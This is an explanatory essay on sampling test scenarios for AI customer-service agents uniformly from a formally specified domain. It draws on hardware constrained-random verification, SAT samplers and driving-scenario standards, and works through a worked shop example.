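# Drawing test scenarios for AI agents uniformly from a formally specified domain

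## Test sets written by hand and test sets defined by rules

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to do things like look up records, change a booking or issue a refund, choosing its next step after each result. Developers usually test an agent on a set of scenarios. A scenario is one complete test setup, consisting of the user's request, the starting data, the tools, and the events the environment will produce while the agent works, such as a payment service failing to respond. People or language models write most scenarios one at a time.

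Test cases can also be generated from rules, as chip designers have long done. The tester describes the conditions the system must handle as variables, adds rules that exclude impossible combinations, and has a program draw cases at random from the remaining combinations, each with the same or nearly the same probability. For an AI agent, the set of all scenarios that the variables and rules allow is its operational domain, and the test set is a random sample from that domain.

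### Fixed lists of tasks

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for language models between January 2022 and August 2026. About 95% of the papers from the first eight months of 2026 use a fixed collection of questions, tasks or starting states, about the same share as in 2024. The share of papers that test agents changed far more, rising from 9% in January to August 2024 to 28% in the same months of 2026. Among the 2026 papers, 79% use material that people wrote or that comes from real-world records, and about half use material from generative models. The categories overlap, and a language model assigned them, so only the large differences are meaningful.

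*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that work in customer-relationship software, is a recent list of this kind, with 555 tasks. Some come from five applications that the builders developed and reviewed with practitioners, and the others adapt 22 families of workflows from a public collection of agent recipes. The builders checked that each task is well formed and that a reference solution reaches the required end state. Neither the choice of sources nor these checks define the larger set of tasks that the 555 are a sample of. Many companies have no such list. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. Five teams had built their own test sets, four of them from existing test cases, logs and support tickets.

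The weakness of a handwritten test set is that its pass rate describes only the tasks in it. If an agent passes 95 out of 100 tasks drawn at random from a stated population, 95% is an estimate of the pass rate over the whole population, and a textbook formula gives the margin of error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that a benchmark reports a number about specific items, such as 430 correct answers out of 500, and hardly anyone cares about those items. People are interested in the number because they expect it to generalize.

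*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because they allow for the selection of the items, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The wider error bars still depend on the items behaving like a random draw from the universe, and a hand-written list usually comes with no definition of that universe.

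Few benchmarks draw their test items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Of these, 43.3% included new items written by hand, and 31.2% included items generated by language models. Only 17.1% included any items drawn at random from a defined task space, and 7.0% used that method alone. The review gives an example of what can go wrong when items are not drawn at random. A mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. This is sensible for students, but a model's score on the exam would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

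Agent tests reflect similar habits in their authors. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Matter of TASTE* that tool combinations "vary with author choice" when an author writes a story first and then works out which tools it requires. They instead sampled sequences of tool calls first and built tasks around them, in the three customer-service domains of an established benchmark, τ²-bench. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original tasks and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. It is hard to tell how much of that drop is due to the narrowness of the original test set, because Keren and colleagues also deliberately made the new tasks harder, with vaguer users and decoy records in the database.

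Hand-written tasks are still useful. Their authors know the right answer to each one and can include the exact case that cost the company money last year. A tester can keep a list of such tasks and also draw a random sample from the specified domain.

### Constrained-random testing

Hardware engineers faced the same difficulty with chips. A processor accepts far more input sequences than anyone can simulate, and an engineer who writes tests one by one covers the situations that come to mind. In constrained-random verification, the engineer writes rules that the inputs must obey, and a program generates random inputs that obey them. The engineer then simulates the design on these inputs and checks whether it behaves as expected. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014) describes this as the main approach in industry to checking the function of complex digital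 designs. The paper adds that the method's effectiveness depends on how good the rules are and how random the generated inputs are.

A constraint is a rule that every valid scenario must satisfy. Accellera's *SystemVerilog 3.1 Random Constraints* (2002), a proposal for a language in which engineers describe and test circuits, opens with a constraint that a 16-bit memory address must end in two zero bits. That one line replaces a list of 16,384 legal addresses. The engineer can also switch the constraint off by name and deliberately generate illegal addresses to test how the design handles them.

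With many constraints, finding even one set of values that satisfies them all can be hard, and solvers are designed to do it. A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Test constraints are easy to write in this form. For example, if one variable stands for "the request is a cancellation" and another for "the order is still processing", the rule that customers can cancel only orders in processing becomes "the first is false or the second is true". An SMT solver also handles numbers, bit-vectors, arrays and similar data, so a tester can write "the refund is at most the price paid" directly.

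A solver stops at the first solution it finds, which depends on its search strategy, so it does not produce a random sample by itself. Testers need another program, a sampler, to spread the draws over all the solutions.

*A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) gives the usual argument for spreading tests evenly: modern hardware is so complex that it is hard to predict which input will expose a bug, so every valid input is as likely to do so as any other. This assumes that engineers don't know where the bugs are. An engineer who suspects a particular component has good reason to test it more heavily, and the language in Accellera's proposal has weights for that purpose.

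Uniform sampling was also harder to implement than to specify. Accellera required the solver to give all legal combinations of values the same probability. Eleven years later, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that industrial tools either scaled poorly or used heuristics with no guarantee of uniformity on large problems. Listing every solution and picking one at random was infeasible because some of their constraint sets had around 2<sup>100</sup> solutions.

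*On Uniformly Sampling Traces of a Transition System (Extended Version)* (2020) points out that the usual hardware tools pick random inputs at particular steps of a simulation, which guarantees nothing about the distribution of complete runs. An agent's work also takes many steps. A scenario here fixes the environment's events in advance, so one draw selects them all, though the agent's own choices can still vary from run to run.

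The oracle is the procedure that determines whether the agent passed a run. Whoever writes a task by hand can store the correct end state with it. When a program has just drawn the scenario, the oracle must compute the correct outcome from the scenario's values, using a general rule that the tester has to write.

Fixed lists of test scenarios already contain errors in the tasks and in how outcomes are judged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten agent benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed methods of judging outcomes in seven. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, has been revised, but according to *J-tau* (2026) it still contains tasks that no agent can solve or that have no single correct result. An audit of agents that operate computers, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), traced seven recorded failures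 (4.7%) to broken tasks, some of which depended on search engines that no longer worked. When scenarios are covered by a general rule, a single error in the rule can make the verdicts on thousands of them wrong, though correcting the rule fixes them all.

### A customer-service agent with 8,100 valid scenarios

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles four kinds of request, and eight variables describe the agent's operational domain.

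| Variable | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Request | refund, exchange, cancellation, address change | 4 |
| Order status | processing, shipped, delivered, returned | 4 |
| Payment method | card, bank transfer, store credit | 3 |
| Customer tier | basic, silver, gold | 3 |
| Time since purchase | five bands, from the most recent to the oldest | 5 |
| Tool fault | none, timeout, error message, outdated data, incomplete reply | 5 |
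| Another customer with the same name | yes, no | 2 |
| Precision of wording | exact, loose, vague | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 21,600 combinations. Many of them make no sense, such as the cancellation of an order that the customer has already sent back. Four constraints remove these:

- a cancellation requires an order in processing;
- an exchange requires a delivered order;
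- a refund requires a delivered or a returned order;
- an address change requires an order that is processing or shipped.

Six of the 16 pairs of request and status are valid. The other six variables can take any of their values, which gives 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 1,350 combinations for each valid pair and 6 × 1,350 = 8,100 valid scenarios in total.

Uniform sampling is easy for a domain this small. A program picks all eight values independently, checks the constraints, and starts again if the combination breaks one. Each valid scenario has a probability of exactly 1 in 8,100. Since 6 of the 16 pairs are valid, the program needs 16/6, or about 2.7, attempts per scenario on average. Rich's *SystemVerilog Constraints*, a paper for hardware engineers, uses an example with the same proportions, in which the first of two numbers from 0 to 3 must be smaller than the second, so 6 of the 16 pairs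 are valid. The method becomes impractical when valid combinations are rare. Thirty independent constraints that each exclude half of the combinations would leave about one in a billion.

A programmer who wants to avoid wasted attempts might have the generator first pick one of the four requests, then pick one of the statuses that request allows, and then fill in the rest. This generator produces only valid scenarios and can produce all of them, but it does not draw them uniformly.

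| Request and status | Uniform draw | Request first, then status |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, processing | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Exchange, delivered | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Refund, delivered | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Refund, returned | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Address change, processing | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Address change, shipped | 1/6 | 1/8 |

Cancellations have only one possible status, so that status receives the whole quarter, while refunds split their quarter between statuses. A particular cancellation scenario therefore comes up with probability 1 in 5,400 and a particular refund scenario with probability 1 in 10,800. Nobody would notice this difference by reading the scenarios one at a time, because each of them is valid.

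The effect can be very large. Accellera describes a one-bit control variable and a 32-bit data variable that must be zero whenever the control bit is 1. Under a uniform draw, the control bit is 1 about once in four billion draws. If the engineer tells the solver to choose the control bit first, that bit is 1 half the time. An engineer may well want the second behavior, but the uneven shares in the shop's generator are an unintended result of the order in which the programmer wrote the steps.

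Suppose the agent has one serious fault. When a customer has returned an order, the agent pays a refund straight away. If the payment tool times out, the agent looks the customer up again before retrying. Orders in the oldest time band sit in an archive that the agent can search only by name, and it takes the first match. So the agent pays the wrong person when it refunds a returned order from the oldest time band, the payment tool times out, and another customer has the same name. If any one of these conditions is missing, the agent behaves correctly.

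Payment method, customer tier and wording make no difference, so the fault affects 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 8,100 valid scenarios, or 1 in 300. Under the step-by-step generator the probability is 1/8 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/2, or 1 in 400, so the same number of tests triggers the fault a quarter less often on average than under uniform drawing. A hand-written list triggers it only if the author happens to combine all the conditions in one task, and no one can assign a probability to that. Real customers could trigger the fault at a very different rate, which depends on the deployment distribution, meaning how often each scenario occurs in real use.

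The shop could run all 8,100 scenarios, but this quickly becomes impossible as domains grow. Forty variables with three values each have about 12 billion billion combinations before any constraints are applied. For domains of that size, the case for random sampling depends on how close to uniform a sampler can be proved to be, how large a set of constraints it can handle in reasonable time, and how much of the domain a practical number of draws covers. It also depends on whether such a sample offers any protection against a catastrophic failure so rare that the sample will probably miss it.

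## Writing down the domain an agent must handle

A sampler draws only from the domain it receives, so every sample misses whatever the variables or constraints leave out. Engineers of self-driving vehicles have the most experience writing such domains, and agent testers can borrow much of their vocabulary.

### Operating conditions for automated vehicles

The industry standard SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain of a driving system as the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats this definition and notes that the conditions can include environmental and geographical limits, the time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. In an example from ASAM, which sets standards for vehicle testing, a low-speed shuttle might have a domain of fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists,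 while a motorway system might have a domain of four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. Tests of the shuttle must therefore include cyclists, while tests of the motorway system can leave out cyclists and wet roads because both are outside its domain.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft of those rules required manufacturers to describe their system's domain, including geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

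When a domain is described in ordinary words, people can disagree about what it includes, such as whether a road in light drizzle counts as dry. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, attributes many misunderstandings in the field to ambiguous definitions and proposes formal ones. Engineers can also write a domain in a machine-readable format, such as the one ASAM publishes, so that a program can check whether a given situation belongs to it.

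### Concrete, logical and abstract scenarios

Engineers working on automated driving classify scenarios by how much they leave unspecified. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines three kinds, with small examples.

A concrete scenario fixes the whole course of events. In one example, a car starts at the point (−50, 100) and moves for 20 seconds at a constant velocity of (10, −5), so it ends at (150, 0). A tester usually can't write this down in advance, because the course of events depends on what the system under test does. Neurohr and colleagues therefore also define a version that fixes only the starting scene and leaves the rest to the models running in the simulator.

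A logical scenario has parameters in place of some fixed values. For example, a car starts at position 0 and drives at a constant speed between 1 and 3. Choosing a speed of 2 turns this into one concrete scenario.

An abstract scenario is a formula that a course of events must satisfy. For example, the car starts at (−50, 100) with the velocity given above and eventually either reaches (150, 0) at the same velocity or stops at (0, 0). Any course of events that satisfies the formula belongs to the scenario, whatever happens in between.

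Abstract scenarios are more compact than logical ones but harder to sample. A formula of fixed length can allow two continuations at each of *n* steps and so describe 2<sup>n</sup> different runs, whereas a logical scenario would need a parameter space with that many values. To sample a logical scenario, a program only has to pick the parameters, and Neurohr and colleagues report that it usually takes seconds to generate thousands of starting points. For an abstract scenario, a solver has to find a course of events that satisfies the formula, and for some logics no algorithm can do this in every case.

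The shop's table of eight variables is a logical scenario with conditions that link its parameters. One choice of values gives the starting point of a concrete scenario, and the record of the agent's run completes it. The original definition of logical scenarios allowed such conditions, for example that one car must be slower than another. Neurohr and colleagues note that practitioners overlooked this option, so the industry's standard format left it out. The shop needs these conditions because 13,500 of its 21,600 combinations of values break at least one.

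Scenic, a programming language for driving scenarios, adds probabilities. Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, used it to test Apollo, an open-source autopilot. One Scenic program describes a badly parked car that pulls into the lane of the car under test. Such a program specifies distributions for features such as the positions of both cars and the parked car's behavior. Together, these define a distribution over scenes and behaviors, and each run produces one concrete scenario.

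The program draws the initial scene once, at the start of a run, and sends it to the simulator. At every later time step, the simulator reports the state of the world, the program draws an action for each road user from that user's behavior, and the simulator carries out the actions. When the run ends, a monitor checks it against requirements, such as Apollo always staying at least 5 meters from every other vehicle. Viswanadha and colleagues wrote ten such programs, based on a report by the US road-safety agency. In the program where a pedestrian crosses the road, 54 of 61 runs broke the distance rule when the sampler spread its draws evenly. Apollo ignored pedestrians completely, although its display showed them.

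Whoever writes a Scenic program chooses its distribution, which need not be uniform. Scenic draws a scene, checks it against the constraints, and draws again if it fails, as the shop's simple program does. Neurohr and colleagues point out that this method might never find a valid scene. Viswanadha and colleagues couldn't easily predict which parts of their parameter space would lead to valid simulations, so they measured coverage over the whole space, including any parts that no valid run can reach.

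### What an agent's domain contains

A customer-service agent's surroundings consist of records, messages and tool replies. The domain of such an agent has six parts.

| Part | What the tester writes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting database | The records that exist before the run | Order status, payment method, customer tier, time since purchase, a second customer with the same name |
| User | What the user wants and how they express it | Request, precision of wording |
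| Tools | A schema for each tool: its name, its inputs and the form of its reply | The same in every scenario |
| Policy | What the agent may and may not do | The same in every scenario |
| Events | What the environment does during the run | Tool fault |
| Oracle | How to decide whether the agent passed | Computes the correct end state from the eight values |

The tester could also turn the fixed parts into variables. A ninth variable might switch between two versions of the refund policy to test whether the agent reads the policy it receives or follows a habit from training.

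Events need a trigger as well as a type. The tester doesn't know when the agent will call the payment tool, so "a timeout after 40 seconds" might come before the call or long after it. "The first call to the payment tool times out" works whenever the agent makes that call. With triggers like this, the sampler can choose all the events before the run starts, whereas Scenic draws behavior step by step while the simulation runs.

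A scenario is useless as a test without an oracle, even though the oracle isn't a condition that the agent encounters. The BSI standard on turning driving scenarios into test cases requires every test case to include expected results, along with inputs and steps.

Policy rules and constraints are easy to confuse because they often use the same words. A policy rule limits what the agent may do, and a constraint limits which scenarios the sampler may draw. With *r* for the request and *s* for the order status, three of the shop's constraints are:

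- *r* = cancellation ⇒ *s* = processing
- *r* = exchange ⇒ *s* = delivered
- *r* = refund ⇒ (*s* = delivered ∨ *s* = returned)

The arrow means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". An "if … then" formula is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the first formula has no effect on refunds.

For a SAT solver, each value becomes its own true/false variable, and the third constraint becomes "the request is not a refund, or the order is delivered, or the order is returned". The tester must also add that every order has exactly one status and every customer makes exactly one request. People take this for granted, but the solver enforces only the constraints it is given.

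### Constraints that are too loose or too tight

If the tester forgets the rule that an order has exactly one status, the four status variables can be true in any combination that the other constraints allow. That gives 12 combinations for refunds, 8 for exchanges, 8 for cancellations and 12 for address changes. The total is 40 instead of 6, so the domain grows from 8,100 scenarios to 54,000. In 85% of these scenarios, the order has two or more statuses at once, such as shipped and returned. The agent can't handle such an order sensibly and the oracle has no correct answer for it, so the test results are meaningless. The tester will notice the mistake after reading a few scenarios, though.

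A constraint that is too tight is much harder to notice. Suppose the tester believes that nobody asks for a refund on the oldest orders, and adds a constraint that excludes those requests. This removes 540 scenarios, less than 7% of the domain. The remaining 7,560 are all valid and look as varied as before. But the agent's serious fault, in which it pays the wrong customer, occurs only with refunds in the oldest time band, so the constraint removes all 27 failing scenarios and the tester can't find the fault however many tests they run.

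The shop's original constraints have the same kind of gap. Customers ask to cancel orders that have already shipped, and the agent should refuse. The constraints exclude these requests, so the 8,100 scenarios include only requests the shop can grant. To test refusals, the tester can switch off the constraint that excludes them, as hardware engineers do to generate illegal inputs, and draw from a second domain. The oracle for that domain should check that the agent declines and leaves the order unchanged.

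Leaving a variable out of the domain has the same effect as constraining it to one value. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, describe a truck that reverses automatically into a loading bay while a fixed camera watches for people behind it. The system works only in daylight, and a low sun can blind the camera. They started from a template that follows an international standard and had to add the sun's position. Their domain has about 300 configurable elements, but even a list that long can still omit a hazard that nobody thought to include.

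Testers can use logged conversations to find constraints that are too tight. They fill in the variables for each conversation and check whether it satisfies the constraints. If a customer asked to cancel a shipped order and a constraint rules that out, the domain is too narrow. Checking a known case is often computationally easier than finding a new one, as Neurohr and colleagues note. Logs contain only situations that have already happened. To check for a danger that nobody has met yet, testers can describe it as an extra constraint and use the solver to look for a scenario that satisfies all the constraints. If the solver proves that none exists, the domain excludes the danger.

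Writing constraints by hand takes time and expertise, and much of the content already exists in company manuals. It would be convenient to extract the rules automatically, as the test-generation system MANTRA does. But an automatic translation can be perfectly well formed and still mean something else. Suppose a model reads "customers can cancel only orders in processing" and writes:

- *s* = processing ⇒ *r* = cancellation

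This formula has the implication backwards, so it excludes address changes on orders in processing, which are legitimate, and allows cancellations of shipped, delivered and returned orders. A solver would not report the error, even though the formula removes 1,350 scenarios that belong in the domain and adds 4,050 that don't.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. It reports results from a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for starting situations, actions and goals. A program checked whether each translation was equivalent to a correct one. Without further training, GPT-4o produced well-formed output 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations were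 equivalent to a correct one. The best model with special training reached 34.2%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. The survey also gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers. But models show the same gap between form and meaning when they write formulas in temporal logic, which describes how events follow one another. Leading models get the form right more than 90% of the time, yet Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. They warn that checking an agent against a wrong formula gives false assurance.

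A model can still write the first draft, as long as a person who knows the business checks what the draft means. In a small domain, counting the valid scenarios is an easy check. With the reversed arrow, the shop's domain would have 10,800 scenarios, and a tester who expected 8,100 would look for the reason. Counting would not catch errors that cancel out in the total.

### From values to a prompt and an environment

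The sampler returns eight values, for example refund, returned, card, gold, oldest time band, timeout, another customer with the same name, and vague wording. A program then has to build a test from these values, because an agent can't work on them directly.

1. The program fills the database. It creates a gold customer with a returned order in the archive, paid for by card, and a second customer with the same name.
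2. It sets up the payment tool so that the first call times out.
3. It gives a language model the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows and the instruction to be vague. The model writes the opening message and plays the customer for the rest of the conversation.
4. It computes the correct end state for the oracle: one refund for the price of the order, paid to the customer who returned it.

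Each step involves details that the eight values leave open, such as names, prices and exact dates, and some of these details affect the result. The faulty agent takes the first match for a name, so it pays the wrong customer only if that customer's record comes first. None of the eight variables covers the order of the records. The 27 failing scenarios fail because the program always puts the wrong customer first. If the program always put the right customer first, the fault would never show up, even with the same sampled values.

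The environment must also produce the conditions the values describe. The simulator in the truck study accepts any position of the sun, but Skoglund and colleagues judged that it couldn't reproduce glare reliably, so they moved the low-sun tests to a physical scale model. For an agent, the corresponding check is whether a tool that should return outdated data does so in the same form as the real tool.

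The customer's message can vary the most. "You got my jacket back ages ago, where's my money?" and "still waiting on that refund" both fit the values above, as do many other messages. Sampling is uniform over assignments of values, so each valid scenario has a probability of 1 in 8,100, but this doesn't determine how likely any particular message is.

Drawing the values first and then writing the text keeps the three levels of precision equally common, however many wordings each one has. A uniform draw over texts wouldn't do this. If texts can be any length, there are infinitely many of them, and they can't all be equally likely. If length is limited, scenarios that can be phrased in more ways would be drawn more often. There are far more ways to hint at a refund than to ask for one with the exact order number, so vague requests would be far more common in the test set. The tester's choice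 of values also matters, because each of the five time bands gets a fifth of the draws even if they cover very different numbers of days.

An agent may pass a scenario with one wording and fail it with another, so a result applies only to the kind of messages that the model writes. The tester should save the messages with the results, and may also want to check that each message matches its values, since a model told to be vague may still mention the order number.

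### Language models as random generators

Asking a language model to generate random scenarios from the shop's table and constraints is a poor substitute for the sampler, because models are bad at sampling even from much simpler distributions.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw numbers from 15 standard distributions. For each distribution, each model drew 1,000 numbers in a single response and another 1,000 one at a time, in separate calls with no shared memory. Statistical tests then compared the numbers with the requested distribution. With a single response, the median model passed for 7% of the distributions and the best for 40%. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed for none, and the other passed only for a biased coin.

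With 1,000 draws, such tests can detect quite small deviations, so failing one doesn't always matter in practice. But many of the deviations were very large. Zhao and colleagues also asked six models to write multiple-choice questions and to place the correct answer at A, B, C or D with equal probability. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C 54.6% of the time and at A 4.5% of the time, while GPT-4o put it at B 46.8% of the time and at D 5.5% of the time.

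In another of their experiments, which resembles scenario generation, the six models described a person in a coat, and the prompt stated the distribution of each attribute. The color was supposed to be uniform over seven options, but Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, and five of the other six colors rounded to 0%. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the prompt asked for 20%. If a model skewed the shop's test set in this way, choosing a timeout in 1% of scenarios instead of 20% while everything else stayed uniform, the chance of a scenario triggering the agent's fault would fall from 1 in 300 to 1 in 6,000, and if the model never chose a timeout, the fault would never appear.

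In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by making 1,024 separate calls per experiment, mostly to models from the Gemini and Qwen3 families. The models described the requested distribution correctly, but their answers didn't follow it. They picked certain numbers, such as 7 and 42, too often, and the order of the options in the prompt could change which one they picked too often. Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next word didn't solve the problem.

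Training after the initial phase may make the problem worse. Gu and colleagues examined the probabilities that models assigned to the digits 0 to 9. The reasoning version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 put 69% on the digit 3, while the base version put no more than 14% on any digit.

One workaround, listing all earlier draws in the prompt, brought the overall frequencies much closer to uniform, but the model tended to avoid values it had just used, so the draws weren't independent. Another was to let Gemini models write and run code. This failed at first because the code environment behaved the same way in every call, probably due to a fixed random seed. It worked when the model seeded the generator from the clock as the prompt instructed, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always do this.

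The models were poor at making random choices themselves, but they did well when the prompt supplied a random number. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colors, a model can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and find that the number falls in the fifth. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this reliably enough to pass the test for uniform digits.

An ordinary program can do the same conversion instantly and without mistakes, so a language model isn't needed for it. Even if future models learned to draw perfectly, a program would still be the better choice, because its draws take little compute and are repeatable, and a mathematician can prove things about their distribution. The sampler should therefore make all the random choices and pass them to the language model only to be put into words.

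The model will still choose small details as it writes, such as the customer's name, the product and the tone, and here too it will probably use some options more often than others. If testers think one of these details could affect the agent, they should add it to the table as another variable. For example, if customers write in several languages, the sampler should pick the language.

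## What a uniform draw is uniform over

A uniform sampler gives every valid scenario the same probability, but the tester decides what counts as one scenario. The shop's table divides the time since purchase into five bands, but nothing about the shop requires five. Another tester might care more about old orders and split the oldest band into six. That makes ten bands and doubles the domain from 8,100 scenarios to 16,200.

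The agent's fault occurs throughout the original oldest band, so the 27 failing scenarios become 162. The failing share rises from 1 in 300 to 162 in 16,200, or 1 in 100. If the tester splits the most recent band instead, the domain again has 16,200 scenarios but still only 27 failures, so the share drops to 1 in 600, even though the agent is the same and the draw is uniform in all three cases.

A failure rate of 1 in 300 therefore means little without the table that defines the scenarios. Testers can compare two agents on the same table, but a different table could reverse the ranking if one agent fails on old orders and the other on recent ones. Only uneven splits have this effect, because cutting every band in half would double both the number of failing scenarios and the size of the domain, leaving the failure rate unchanged.

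Even with a fixed table, a draw that is uniform over scenarios usually isn't uniform over the values of each variable. Refunds and address changes each have two valid statuses, so each makes up a third of the shop's draws, while cancellations and exchanges make up a sixth each. If a tester instead wanted each request and each status to get a quarter of the draws, cancellations would use up the whole quarter for orders in processing, and exchanges the whole quarter for delivered orders. The sampler could then never draw an address change on an order in processing or a refund for a delivered order. Rich warns hardware engineers that most constraints rule out equal frequencies for the values of every variable at once, unless the variables are independent.

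### Helper variables and duplicates

A SAT solver often works with more variables than the tester wrote, because the program that converts complicated rules into the simple clauses the solver accepts adds helper variables that stand for parts of those rules. In the standard conversion, the Tseitin encoding, the original variables determine the value of every helper, as *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* points out. Each scenario then corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula, so the helpers don't affect the distribution.

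A helper variable skews the draw if it can take either value in some scenarios but not in others. Suppose the tester adds a true/false variable for "the order is in the archive" and specifies that all orders in the oldest band are in the archive, but forgets to specify that other orders are not. Each scenario in the oldest band then has one solution, and every other scenario has two, which differ only in the archive variable. The formula has 1,620 + 2 × 6,480 = 14,580 solutions. A uniform sampler over these solutions picks the oldest band one time in nine instead of one in five, and triggers the fault once in 540 draws on average.

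The remedy is projection, in which the tester gives the sampler a list of the variables that matter, here the eight in the table. The sampler treats solutions that agree on all eight as the same scenario, so each scenario's probability returns to 1 in 8,100, however many copies it has. UniGen, the sampler in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, takes such a list mainly for speed, because the list can be far shorter than the full set of variables. It assumes that the listed variables determine all the others, so a free helper variable like the archive variable would violate that assumption.

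Projection can't remove duplicates that come from the listed variables themselves. If the shop's tool faults affect only the payment tool, and address changes never use that tool, all five values of the fault variable produce the same test for an address change. The 2,700 address-change scenarios therefore give only 540 different tests, each five times as likely to be drawn as any other test. The tester can fix this by adding another constraint that an address change has no tool fault. The domain then shrinks to 5,940 scenarios, and the failing share rises to 1 in 220.

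### Continuous variables

Some conditions vary continuously, such as the time a tool takes to reply. Suppose the delay ranges from 1 to 100 seconds. If the sampler draws uniformly over seconds, about 91% of the delays are longer than 10 seconds. If it draws uniformly over the logarithm of the delay, so that the step from 1 to 10 seconds is as wide as the step from 10 to 100, only 50% are. Both scales are reasonable, but an agent that gives up after 10 seconds would do much worse on the scale in seconds.

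Engineers who test physical systems often replace continuous quantities with a finite list of values. Mancini, Melatti and Tronci (2021), in *Any-horizon uniform random sampling and enumeration of constrained scenarios*, let the input voltage of a power converter vary by up to 30% in either direction, in steps of 5% or 10%. They advise engineers to design such lists carefully, because the best choice depends on the system. The spacing of the values then determines the scale on which a draw is uniform. Time doesn't have to be divided into steps, since *Uniform Sampling for Timed Automata* implements uniform sampling for models with continuous timing. But a draw that is uniform in seconds would still not be uniform in the logarithm of seconds.

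### Uniform draws or explicit weights

The usual argument for uniform draws, that nobody knows where the faults are, applies to software as well as hardware. *Selectively Uniform Concurrency Testing* (Zhao, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) uses it for programs whose parts run at the same time, where a bug may appear only if events happen in a particular order.

*Counting for Random Testing* (Gaudel, 2011) gives an argument for drawing uniformly that holds even if faults are unevenly spread. The probabilities of all 8,100 scenarios add up to 1, so a sampler that gives some scenarios a probability above 1 in 8,100 must give others a probability below it. A uniform draw makes the smallest probability as large as possible, which is the best protection against the worst case, where the only failing scenario is the one the sampler draws least often.

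If the least likely scenario has probability *p*, *N* draws include any given scenario with probability at least 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The tester needs about 24,300 uniform draws for this to reach 95% in the shop's domain. The step-by-step generator, which picks the request first, gives each refund scenario a probability of only 1 in 10,800, so the tester needs about 32,400 draws with it.

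Neither argument helps the tester choose a table. Not knowing where the faults are is no reason to prefer a table with five time bands to one with ten, yet the two lead to different draws. Testers also often have reason to suspect some conditions more than others. Mancini and colleagues, who built a uniform sampler, acknowledge that a search guided toward failures can find some that uniform sampling would take too long to reach.

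Uniform draws can also produce nearly all the tests from one kind of case, because most cases are of that kind. Among lists of up to five digits, 90% have exactly five, since every extra digit multiplies the number of lists by ten. Building lists step by step can instead produce too many short ones. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg et al., 2025) describes a generator that chooses with equal probability, at each step, between ending a list and adding another element. Half of its lists are empty, and a quarter have only one element. Someone testing a sorting function would probably want neither distribution.

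The alternative is to choose the weights explicitly. In Accellera's proposal for hardware testing, an engineer can assign a weight to each value in a range or to the range as a whole. If the shop's tester gives the original oldest band a single weight and lets the six finer bands share it, old orders remain a fifth of the draws and the fault rate stays at 1 in 300. The tester should still check the actual frequencies, because once other constraints apply, the only guarantee under the proposal is that raising a value's weight makes it more likely.

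Working out by hand the weights that make a draw uniform can be hard. In an example from Tjoa and colleagues, a generator first picks one of two groups of letters, {a, b, c} or {c, d, e}, and then picks a letter from that group. With equal weights everywhere, c comes up a third of the time because it belongs to both groups. Each of the five letters comes up 20% of the time if the generator picks the groups equally often and uses weights of 2, 2 and 1 for a, b and c in the first group and 1, 2 and 2 for c, d and e in the second.

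Tjoa and colleagues built Loaded Dice, a system that finds such weights automatically. The tester states a target, such as 10% of trees having height 1 and 30% having height 5. The system computes how the generator's distribution depends on its weights, then adjusts them in small steps to bring the distribution closer to the target. The target can also combine diversity and validity. Before tuning, 66% of the programs from one generator of small programs were invalid and 25% were of a single type. After tuning, neither invalid programs nor any one type made up more than 0.5%.

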